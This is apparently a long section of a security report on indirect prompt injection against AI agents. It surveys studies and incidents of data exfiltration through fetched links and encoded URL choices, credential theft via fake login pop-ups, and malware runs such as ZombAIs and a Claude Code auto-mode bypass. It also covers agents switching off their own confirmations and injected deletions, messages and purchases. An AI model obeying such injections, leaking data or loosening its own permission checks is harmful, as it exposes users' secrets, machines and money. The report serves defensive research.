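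An agent that can fetch pages can leak data without showing the user anything. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to summarise pages that contained injections in the title, description, body or link text. The agent sent at least one request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those runs its answer to the user looked harmless. It never contacted the server in 120 runs on clean pages.

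The 88% figure is weak evidence about commercial products, because the researchers made the attack easy. They put the secret in the model's context and gave the model almost no standing instructions. The finding about harmless answers matters more, because a safety check that examines only an agent's replies to its user would have missed nearly all of these thefts.

Submitting a form sends out whatever the agent types into it. In *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) used this kind of access to steal login details from a browser agent running Llama 3.1. They injected strings that they had optimised by computer.

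*Email* can carry much more data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested agents on 16 tasks in a simulated bank, using injected requests for personal data the agents had seen while working. One request was to email out the user's password. The models complied noticeably less often with requests containing the word "password" than with requests for other data, so an agent that protects passwords may still leak an address or an account balance.

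An attacker doesn't need to run a server if the agent posts the stolen data in a *public comment*. In Brave's attack on the Comet browser, Comet posted the stolen email address and login code in a Reddit reply that anyone could read. The injected comment was hidden from casual readers behind a spoiler tag.

The Comet attack also shows that attackers can steal private data that did not exist when the attack began. Perplexity issued the login code only because the agent triggered it, so deleting old mail would not have prevented the theft.

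Chaikin and Kaul Sahib demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it works. They recommended that browsers check each proposed action against the user's request, ask the user before any sensitive step, and keep agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* notes that Brave's own assistant faces similar challenges.

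### How little traffic a secret needs

Designers can limit outbound channels without closing them, for instance by forbidding the agent to make up new web addresses. The amount of protection this gives depends on the size of the secret.

One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options. A six-digit login code has 1,000,000 possible values, so it holds log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits, less than the 24 bits that a three-letter word takes up in an ordinary text file.

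Suppose an agent can open only addresses from a fixed set of *N*, and the attacker can see which ones it opens. None of the addresses contains private data, but the agent's choice among them can still reveal some. Each request carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a secret with *M* equally likely values needs log₂ *M* / log₂ *N* requests, rounded up to a whole number.

The table gives *k* for a six-digit code and for a random 40-character key, with 64 possible symbols per character, which holds 240 bits.

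| Addresses the agent can choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 40-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 240 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 73 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 25 |
| Any address the agent writes itself | No tight limit | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI's defence targets the last row. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that are already public, and ChatGPT can open those automatically. If an agent tries to open any other address, the system either tells it to find another source or warns the user first. An address containing a user's login code is very unlikely to be in the crawler's records, so this check blocks the simplest leaks. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the same mechanism covers navigation in its Atlas browser.

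The agent can still choose among public addresses. Rehberger notes that a reasonably large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this weakness, according to Embrace The Red.

Browsers may reuse a stored copy of a page instead of requesting it again, and requests can arrive out of order. Rehberger suggests forbidding an agent to open the same address twice in a session. With one address per digit, that would garble most codes, since only 151,200 of the million six-digit codes have no repeated digit. A larger set of addresses could still carry any code. An agent that opens or skips each of 20 addresses can make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different selections, which is more than the number of codes, and this method doesn't depend on the order of requests or require opening any address twice.

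These are limits on what a channel can carry, and the model still has to encode the data correctly. Lan and colleagues tested a related technique in which the agent split a secret into four pieces and sent each separately. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret whole. Splitting the secret probably reduced the attacker's success by more than this difference, because a run counted even if only one piece arrived. The paper's figures for how much leaked are harder to use because it reports fewer leaks within the first three requests than within the first one, which is impossible under its own definition.

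Ayush Paul showed in July 2026 that a website could get Claude, a commercial model, to leak details about its user one letter at a time. Claude's page-fetching tool could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or linked from pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and text that led Claude to spell out the details by following those links. The site obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had retained from earlier conversations. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links found in fetched pages (Willison, 2026). When it launched the tool, Anthropic had warned developers that combining it with untrusted text and sensitive data could leak that data (Willison, 2025).

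Narrow channels protect large files much better than small secrets. At one request per character, a 2,000-character letter would take 2,000 requests, which a monitoring system should notice. A four- or six-digit login code would take only four or six page loads, which look like normal browsing. Login codes usually expire within minutes, so the attacker has to be ready to use them. But a partial leak can be enough, since knowing five digits of a six-digit code leaves only ten codes to try.

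### What this means for lists of permitted sites

A list of permitted sites restricts where data can go. Lan and colleagues compared this with other defences, using 30 runs for each. Without a defence, every attack got data out. A warning in the developer's instructions reduced the success rate to 67%, and combining the warning with tags that marked web text as untrusted reduced it to 57%. The tags alone had no effect. A list of four permitted addresses blocked every attempt, because the software enforced it whatever the model did.

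In those tests, the attacker's server was plainly not on the list. The paper also reports no leaks with two filters that checked addresses for suspicious words or random-looking strings. But the number of attempted leaks fell with these filters too, even though they act only after the model has chosen a request and the model apparently had no information about them. That makes this part of the experiment hard to interpret.

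A real attacker would look for a permitted site that can pass the data on. Antigravity's list of permitted sites included one made for logging requests. The email app Superhuman let its pages load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on that domain and will save data that arrives in an ordinary page request. Willison says Superhuman fixed this quickly after a report in January 2026.

The attacker may also have an account with the permitted service. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack on Claude's code-running environment, which could contact Anthropic's servers. Rehberger's injection had Claude save a past conversation to a file and upload it to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. A check against a list of trusted companies would not have flagged the upload, because it went to Anthropic.

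Redirects are another weakness, because some sites forward visitors to any address named in a link. A request that starts at a permitted site can therefore end at the attacker's. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that combined a redirect on claude.com with the same file service, although the injection arrived through a crafted link rather than a poisoned page. Park warns in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* that attackers can also use well-known sites they have broken into.

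In the Comet attack, the agent posted the stolen data on Reddit, the site the user had asked it to read. A list of allowed sites would have had to include Reddit for the agent to do its task, so it would not have stopped the theft unless it distinguished reading from posting.

A permitted site is therefore safe only if outsiders cannot see any trace of the agent's requests there. A company's internal documentation may meet this condition, but most popular sites do not, because strangers can post on them, open accounts or collect form responses. A six-digit code contains only about 20 bits, so an agent could leak it by changing some public view counters. Limiting the length of outgoing messages helps little, because such a code fits in almost any message.

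### How often agents give data up

The secret in *Silent Egress* was already in the model's context. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, in which the agent had to look up the secret before it could send it. The researchers, from Smart Labs AI, the University of Augsburg and Open Hippo, gave an agent one tool to search a fictional company's internal files, which contained a secret about a project, and another to fetch web pages.

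The user asked for a summary of a blog post. White text on a white background instructed the agent to find the secret and request a web address on the researchers' server that contained it. The team used 89 injection templates in 12 versions each, including the original wording, translations and various encodings. Each of the 28 models faced 1,068 attempts, with no defences beyond its own training.

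Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts. The next most vulnerable model, Mercury, did so in 29.1%. Fifteen of the 28 models leaked it in fewer than 2% of attempts, and six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never did.

Model size did not predict leak rates. The 70-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 leaked data in 6.0% of attempts and the 405-billion-parameter version in 0.1%, but in the Qwen3 family the larger model leaked more often (28.3% against 8.2%). Models from the same company tended to have similar rates. Rall and colleagues credit OpenAI's low rates to training that teaches models to rank the developer's and user's instructions above text from tools. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not confirm it because it did not vary the training.

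An average over 1,068 attempts also differs from the risk an attacker poses, because the attacker can pick whichever injection works best. The strongest templates, in their original wording, succeeded against up to about 30% of the models, and several of them were jailbreaks that had been public since 2023. A score of zero shows only that a model resisted this set of injections, which the researchers had not adapted to it. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the wide spread between models is now more informative than any single rate.

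Tests of finished browsers gave worse results. LayerX, a browser security company, built a web page containing a game that led agents to act as if their normal rules did not apply. To win, the agent had to copy login details from an account the user was signed in to. LayerX tried this on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and all six gave the details to the attacker.

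LayerX used a harmless test file. It did not say how many times it tested each product, so the result shows that all six could fail but not how often. The user had also asked the agent to play the game, which gives the attacker a better chance than a page the agent merely passes through. LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed it, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. Mascellino (2026) reported in June, in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, that Anthropic had attempted a fix that failed.

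LayerX recommends that a browser ask the user before its agent reads from a logged-in account. This would interrupt the theft before the agent had any data to send, so the defense does not depend on finding every way the agent could send data out.

### When the page asks for a login

Agents also meet pages that openly ask for private data. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned 80 web pages and added a pop-up to each, with a message tailored to the page saying that the visitor had to log in to continue. The pop-up had a close button and a button that led to a login form the researchers controlled. Browser agents then worked on 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. The researchers did not use these tasks when writing the pop-ups.

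When the agent program Browser-Use ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, it clicked through to the login form in 93% of tasks on average and typed in sensitive information in 86%. Given nine attempts, every model leaked data on all 80 pages. Three agent programs running on GPT-4o had an average leak rate of 79%.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to finish the login once they had started. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 leaked less, mostly because they left forms incomplete, stopped early or went back to the original task. Guo and colleagues conclude that being better at completing tasks can make an agent more vulnerable to this attack. The defences they tried, including extra instructions and supervision of the agent's actions, reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

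The experiment included fake credentials in the background information for each task. This may have inflated the leak rate, because an agent given login details with a task could reasonably infer that it should use them. But people do give agents credentials for one site and then send the agents to other sites. The agent must then decide which site should receive the credentials, and the agents in this experiment did so poorly.

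An agent that starts a session with no credentials or other private data can still acquire some by asking the user. Suppose a page summariser cannot open links or reach any account. An injection leads it to say that the rest of the article requires a login and to ask for the user's password. If the user types it in, the password enters the agent's context. The agent's access to private data therefore extends to anything the attacker can get the user to tell it.

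The agent still cannot pass the password on without an outbound channel, so the second condition still protects the user. A browser agent would have many ways to send it. The protection also fails if the summariser persuades the user to send the password, for instance by naming a website in plain text and telling the user to log in there. The agent then neither reads nor sends the password. In the notation for permissions, {audience} alone is enough for data theft when the user cooperates, as it is for malware.

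*LoginTrap* is the closest evidence on this case, but it measures only what agents do once they have a password, not how often people would give their own agent one. People might do so more readily than they would enter a password on an unfamiliar web page, since an assistant that does errands online has legitimate reasons to ask for a login.

Designers can at least avoid making it routine for agents to ask users for passwords. If a user types a password directly into a site while the agent is not reading the page, or lets a password manager fill it in, the password stays out of the agent's context. A password manager also checks the site's address, so it normally won't offer the password on a cloned page at a different address. However, it cannot stop a user from pasting the password into the chat.

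## Running malicious code

An attacker who can run a program on a user's machine can often use that program to steal data, without needing the agent to send it. The attacker can also install more software and keep access to the machine after the agent has finished its task.

### Three meanings of "malware"

In writing about AI agents, "malware" can mean a harmful program that the agent recommends, a harmful program that the agent runs, or injected text that itself works like a program. Each requires different permissions.

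In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an injection could make Bing Chat recommend a malicious download. The injection asked the chatbot only to persuade the user to follow a link, and Bing Chat presented the link as an urgent security update for the Edge browser. The researchers thought the attack was more dangerous when the chatbot listed the link among its suggestions for further reading, where users expect links. The attack works even if the agent has no tools, as long as the user trusts its answer and opens the download.

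An agent can run programs itself if it has a command line or can open files on a desktop with the mouse and keyboard. An attacker can then get malware to run by manipulating the model, without having to trick a person.

The last and least familiar meaning is running "promptware". Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) use this name in *The Promptware Kill Chain* for text, images or audio that make a model carry out malicious activity by abusing an application's permissions. The model acts on the injected text much as a computer runs a program. There may be no malicious file for antivirus software to find when it scans files. Promptware can do harm with almost any tool, but it can run conventional programs only if the application's tools give it access to a command line.

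| Meaning of "malware" | What causes the harm | What the agent needs | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended download | A conventional program on the user's machine | An answer the user trusts | Download and open the program |
| Program run by the agent | A conventional program on the machine the agent controls | A command line or control of a desktop | Nothing, unless the agent must ask for approval |
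| Injected text as the program | The model, acting on the text | Any tool at all | Nothing, unless the agent must ask for approval |

Brodt and colleagues divide a full promptware attack into seven stages, adapted from the analysis of conventional break-ins. The text enters the context, overcomes the model's refusals, finds out what the application can reach, saves itself for later sessions, fetches further instructions, spreads to other systems and finally does its damage. They sorted 36 studies and incidents by these stages. At least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages according to their abstract, but at least 15 according to their introduction. The stages help in planning defences because a designer can try to interrupt an attack at any of them. But the term "promptware" is broad, so a report that an agent "executed malware" might mean that a stranger now controls the computer,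 or only that the agent forwarded an email.

### ZombAIs: remote control through a web page in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Computer Use, which let its Claude model operate a computer by looking at screenshots and running commands. Within days, Johann Rehberger used it to put a machine under an attacker's control, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*. The model is long out of date, but later attacks have repeated the stages of this one.

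Rehberger set up a command-and-control server, the kind intruders use to control machines they have broken into. He built a program that connects any computer running it to that server, and put the program on a website.

The attack began when Claude opened a page on that site in Firefox. Rehberger first tried to get Claude to fetch the program from the command line, but Claude objected that the address was untrusted. He then tried a single sentence that passed the program off as a support tool, which is closer to how criminals trick people.

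Claude clicked the link and downloaded the file. It first looked for the file in the wrong folder, then searched the disk, found it, gave it permission to run, and started it. The page included a request to run the file, but no instructions for finding it or changing its permissions. The program then connected to the server, and Rehberger could run commands on Claude's machine.

Once the malicious program is running, the attacker no longer needs the model. The program keeps running regardless of what Claude reads or refuses next, and switching to a better-trained model would not remove it.

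Claude's search for the file also shows that an injection can be vaguer than ordinary malware, because an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar machine where a fixed script may fail. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a coding agent after an injection told it to look for cloud credentials. The agent started to scan the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the full scan was inefficient.

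*ZombAIs* reports a successful demonstration but gives no success rate. Anthropic's documentation had already warned about this danger. Rehberger treated it as a design problem common to such agents and did not report a fix.

### Claude Code in August 2026

Since August 14, 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have started in "auto mode" by default on individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

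Anthropic had evidence that users were poor at deciding which actions to approve. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, though the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects.

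Anthropic had also published a commissioned benchmark in which no injection succeeded against its Opus 5 model in auto mode. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), asked whether that result would hold against an attack built for this target.

Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a website that looked like an archive of old notebooks. The site offered the notebook records as a download in an unusual format, with a program to decode them. Claude refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder. Rehberger had counted on this refusal. When Claude ran its decoder among the downloaded files, the decoder loaded one of them as if it were a standard component, and that file contained the attacker's code. The code contacted a command-and-control server and opened the Calculator application, a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker would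 run.

Rehberger ran three variants five times each, and each variant succeeded three or four times, a rate of 60% to 80%, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page*. These rates are very imprecise because there were so few runs. For four successes in five attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to above 99%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. They show that someone who studies Claude Code closely can get past auto mode, but they are little help in estimating how often the average hostile page would.

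In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, pointed out that the classifier had let the malware start and then kept Claude from stopping it.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier", not a security guarantee. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic also said that it does not expect a classifier to catch a determined attack made of individually harmless steps, and that it regards operating-system isolation combined with network traffic controls as the real boundary. Neither account mentions a fix.

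The reply is consistent with Anthropic's statement at launch that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". It is harder to reconcile with making auto mode the default, since many users never change a default and may assume the default is safe to use without a sandbox. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Going back to manual approval might not have helped. A commenter in Recursing's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, a Hacker News discussion of the attack, argued that it would work just as well in manual mode, or against a person who received the same archive and ran code in its folder. That seems plausible, because most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and every command in this attack looked routine.

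### The dispute over whether this was prompt injection

Rehberger presented the attack as indirect prompt injection. Hyperpape, a user of the discussion site Lobste.rs, objected that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed, and called it "more of a confused environment attack". A commenter on Hacker News compared it to a trojan, a harmful file disguised as a useful one, tailored to Claude's habits. Another noted that an attacker can learn those habits in advance because every customer gets the same model.

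Rehberger's post contains an answer to this objection. He writes that attackers commonly make the harmful route look like the best way to complete the user's task, instead of telling the model what to do.

Some researchers do use a definition wider than obeying instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide the model's context into instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. Trusted data includes facts that a tool supplies, such as the name of the person who posted a comment. The wording of the comment is untrusted. An attacker can add text *A* only to *U*. In the familiar attack, which they call instruction injection, the model responds almost as if *A* were part of its instructions:

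LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In what they call agent data injection, the model responds almost as if *A* were trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

An attacker can comment on an issue on a software project's GitHub page and forge the formatting so that the model mistakes part of the comment for a separate one by the project's maintainer. A coding agent working on that issue then runs the commands the fake comment recommends. The agent is still trying to do the user's task, but it is wrong about who gave the advice. Choi and colleagues used this method to run code on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Against the strongest defences they tested, instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and data injection up to 50%. All three companies acknowledged the reports, and the researchers were still in contact with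 them at the time of publication.

Rehberger's attack does not quite fit this wider definition either. Choi and colleagues' attack depends on the model misidentifying where text came from. Claude could have correctly identified the source of every text in the archive and still have lost control of the machine, because the Python programming language, not Claude, loaded the wrong file. If hijacking means that the agent pursues the attacker's aim instead of the user's, Claude was not hijacked, because it was still working on the summary of the site. In one variant, the attacker's code started a second Claude session, which ran commands on the machine. That session served the attacker, but the attacker had given it the task directly, as a user would.

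Willison's name for the attack therefore seems more accurate than Rehberger's. The distinction affects the choice of defences, because training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not have prevented the last step. It also shows that the condition for harm given earlier, that attacker text must enter the agent's context, is incomplete. For code execution, it can be enough for an attacker's file to reach a folder where the agent runs programs.

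More conventional injections can also still make agents run malicious code. *Exploit Brief*, from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI and society, describes an attack on agents that check software for security flaws. The attacker places injections throughout the source code of a library, which is code that other programs reuse, and a user then asks the agent whether the library is safe. The attack led to code execution in Claude Code's auto mode with models including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and in the comparable mode of Codex with GPT-5.5.

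### Agents that can change their own settings

Many coding agents keep their settings in ordinary files. An agent that can edit those files may be able to give itself permissions that its user withheld.

GitHub Copilot had this flaw in 2025. Its agent mode in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, could create and change files in the project folder without asking, but needed the user's confirmation to run a command. A setting in a file in that folder could turn off all such confirmations.

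Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Rehberger exploited this. A developer asks Copilot about a file that contains an injection. Copilot follows the injection and changes the setting, which lets it run the attacker's commands without confirmation. Rehberger put the injection in source code because that was easiest to test, but notes that a web page could carry it too. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. He also used it to connect a developer's machine to a command-and-control server, as in *ZombAIs*.

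Copilot's permission to edit files therefore let it run anything, even if the developer had kept confirmations on, because the agent could turn them off.

Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in its August updates. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, had found it independently. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) records Microsoft's severity rating of 7.8 out of 10. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of the flaw but rated its technical impact as "total", according to the flaw's official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025).

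In November 2025 Marzuk announced a way around the first fix and said that Microsoft had released a second one, according to a post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*.

Rehberger had warned Microsoft that the confirmation setting was only one of several routes. Copilot could also write to a file that defines tasks for the editor to run, or add malicious tool servers to the project. When developers use several agents in one project, one agent can also loosen another's settings. Liu and colleagues list related flaws in Cursor, Codex, Claude Code and the editor Zed. In one Claude Code case, a poisoned settings file in a project ran code before the developer saw the prompt about whether to trust the project.

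Rehberger's preferred remedy is for a person to approve every file change before the agent makes it. Because people approve requests so readily, it is probably safer to keep security settings where the agent cannot write. GitHub still relies on confirmations for other actions. In tests of Copilot reported by the technology news site The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model but could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users need to keep watching what the model does.

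### What an attacker gains on a developer's machine

Developers' computers are attractive targets because they hold credentials for many other systems. Liu and colleagues measured what hijacked coding agents would do with this access. They wrote 314 injections and placed them in coding rule files, which developers often download to guide an agent's style of work. They then gave the agents Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary tasks in five real software projects. The injections' success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

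The agents searched for credentials to Amazon's cloud service and for SSH keys, files that let a developer log in to other machines without a password. They also created user accounts, changed how the system checks logins, and scheduled commands to run repeatedly so that the attacker would keep access.

The test used mid-2025 versions of both products. It also favoured the attacker, because an agent is supposed to follow a rule file but treat a web page only as information. However, Liu and colleagues report that in versions of Cursor before 2.0, a website with hidden instructions could also lead the agent to run commands on the developer's machine without approval.

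Stolen *keys* may give an attacker access to a company's servers and cloud accounts. They work until the company replaces them, even if the developer's machine has already been cleaned. Private *source code* is valuable in itself, and an attacker can also search it for weaknesses or for passwords that programmers have left in it.

Attackers can reach the most computers by gaining a *route into published software*. They add code to a program that other people install, so one compromised developer or publishing system can affect thousands of computers. The unauthorised version of Cline released in February 2026 had about 4,000 downloads, according to an account quoted by LWN (2026), a news site about Linux and free software. It added OpenClaw through a script that ran on installation. One LWN reader wondered why the intruder had chosen OpenClaw, since the same script could have installed a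 program for controlling the machine remotely.

Installation scripts of this kind also make it harder to interpret tests that score agents on separate harmful actions. *CARI* (2026) tested injections against Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacks succeeded in 61.3% of attempts against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code, compared with 84.7% and 98.0% when the same models ran in a simple research agent. Both products resisted every attempt to add an attacker's SSH key to the machine, but they installed an untrusted package in 93% to 100% of attempts. A package that runs a script during installation could add the key itself, so an agent that refuses to add the key directly may still let the attacker in.

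*CARI* also notes that the attacks with the largest drops used openly security-related commands and file paths. Those results cannot show whether the agents resisted the action or only its wording.

### How a sandbox changes the outcome

A sandbox limits which files, credentials and networks a program can reach, regardless of the model's output. After the Claude Code attack, Rehberger advised running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network traffic, monitoring them, and keeping home folders, SSH keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. Restricting network traffic hinders legitimate work, since an agent often needs to fetch packages and documentation.

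If the machine in the *ZombAIs* demonstration had been a sandbox with restricted network access, Claude could still have opened a poisoned page on a permitted site, downloaded the program and run it, but the program could not have contacted its server. In a sandbox with open network access, the attacker would have gained control of an environment that held only what the user had put there. A Hacker News commenter made the same point about the August 2026 attack, which would be "comparatively harmless" in a sandbox even with every approval switched off.

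Sandboxing protects keys best. An attacker cannot steal a key that is not in the sandbox, or publish a release from it without publishing credentials. Source code is harder to protect because the agent needs it for its work. If the attacker's code runs inside the sandbox, only the network restrictions keep the project from leaking. These have the same weakness as lists of permitted sites, which is that some permitted sites will pass data on to strangers.

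The boundary must also be outside the agent's control. Copilot's confirmations were not, because Copilot could switch them off. Liu and colleagues report that before version 2.3 of Cursor, some commands built into the command line bypassed its list of permitted commands, even when the list was empty. An operating system can deny access to a file even when the agent's software fails to recognise a dangerous command.

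A coding agent in a sandbox can still cause harm through the files it produces, because they are meant to leave the sandbox and run elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that taking away an agent's direct access to the command line did not stop all their attacks, because the agent could write harmful commands into source files that developers would later run in their normal work. A sandbox does not prevent this either. If the sandbox shares the project folder with the developer's usual editor, the agent could also change a settings file inside the sandbox, and the editor would act on the change outside it. Developers can reduce these risks by making settings files read-only for the agent and by reviewing and testing its code before it leaves the sandbox, though a reviewer may miss a few harmful lines in a large change.

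## Spending money, sending messages and deleting data

A sandbox that keeps an attacker's program away from a user's credentials doesn't help when the agent's job is to use those credentials. An agent that can buy a train ticket can also buy something else, and one that can tidy a mailbox can delete everything in it. The attacker then doesn't need malware or a way to get data out, because the agent does the harm through ordinary actions that the user's account allows.

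Sending messages requires the permission {audience}, and the other harms in this group require {change}. How bad these harms are depends largely on whether the user can reverse them.

| Action | What the agent must be able to do | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Spend from a wallet | Generally only if the recipient sends the money back |
| Card payment | Use a saved card or a checkout page | Often, through the seller or the bank |
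| Shop order | Place orders from the user's account | Usually, by cancelling or returning it |
| Message in the user's name | Send mail or post | No, once somebody has read it; the user can only explain |
| Changed account setting | Edit settings or approve access | The setting, yes; its effects in the meantime, often not |
| Deleted file or record | Delete from storage or a database | Only while a copy exists in the trash or a backup |

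In every case, the user first has to notice.

### Deleted files, sent messages and changed settings

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the security company Straiker had demonstrated a deletion attack on the Comet browser. The user had let Comet read their Gmail and move, rename and delete files in their Google Drive. They asked it to complete the recent "organization tasks" in their inbox. An email from the attacker contained instructions to organise the Drive, delete loose files and check that everything looked tidy. Comet deleted the user's files without asking for confirmation. Straiker called this a "wiper", which usually means malware that destroys data permanently. But Straiker's *Stop unwanted and shadow AI agents this holiday season* shows the files in Drive's trash, so the user could have restored them if they had noticed in time.

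Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in *Fooling AI Agents* that it found a live web page with a hidden command to delete the reader's database. If an agent obeyed, the owner might be able to recover the data only from backups. Unit 42 rated the page "critical" because of what its author wanted, and does not report that any agent complied.

The clearest demonstration involving messages is in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An attacker's email contained instructions for the Atlas browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. OpenAI found this attack with a model it had trained to write injections. That model could test each draft on a simulated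 agent and read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see. OpenAI then trained Atlas's agent against the new attacks and released the updated version to all users. OpenAI says it designed its agents to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, but does not say whether the demonstration included that step.

Settings that an agent changes can keep causing harm after the agent has stopped. Hossen's agents registered a webhook, an outside address that would keep receiving the account's billing events until somebody removed it. The user can easily remove the webhook but cannot take back the events already sent. In other attacks, the agents approved an outside app. The approval screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged", but this did not stop them in any of the 53 undefended attacks.

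### Purchases close to what the user wanted

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether injections could make agents buy things in a working replica of an online shop. They put the injections only where a real seller or customer could write, such as in reviews and product descriptions. They tested two browser agents, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

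The researchers varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's. When the attacker's product was in the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. With a product from another category, success fell to 31% and 28%. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the attack succeeded in 6% and 28% of runs.

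The most successful attacks were also the least disruptive. When the attack promoted a product in the category the user wanted, the user's task went noticeably wrong in only 8% to 13% of runs. A user who asked for headphones would receive headphones, and might never learn that a review had influenced the agent's choice. They would therefore have little reason to return the order, even though doing so is easy.

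Better agents may be more exposed to this attack. BrowserUse made the attacker's purchase in 97% of runs that started at the injected text and 71% of runs that started at the shop's home page. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents failing before they reached the injected text, so an agent that navigates more reliably would reach it more often.

Sellers can lose money too. In another test, a hostile review contained an instruction to cancel an order. GPT-5 complied in 56% of runs when the review's star rating matched its negative text, but in only 19% when the rating was positive. Gemini complied in 86% of runs in both cases. Comparing the rating with the text therefore helps some models, but an attacker who writes the review can choose a rating that matches.

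Attacks that stay close to the user's task also work better outside shopping. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed set of unrelated targets with targets that kept most of a correct answer but introduced an error or a harm. All seven models tested were more vulnerable to the closely related attacks. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections, attacks succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks with the fixed targets and 36.7% with the subtly wrong ones. Some of that gap may come from tailoring, because the researchers generated the second set separately for each task. Tailoring is less likely to explain Wang and colleagues' results across product categories, since they used one attack template throughout.

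### The fake software licence

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler described two campaigns on live websites. The first used false documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2.

Its author filled the page with terms that developers search for when an installation fails, which pushed it up the search results. An agent trying to fix such an error could find the page without anyone sending it a link. Hidden text and data written for search engines presented the error as a missing licence key, which the agent could fix by buying a $3 developer licence. The page offered a card checkout and code for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, it generated a fake key to make the purchase appear to have worked.

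People who opened the page saw the same payment options, so it was also an ordinary scam. Zscaler linked it to ten code repositories under one GitHub account, each pointing to a similar site. Some of those sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

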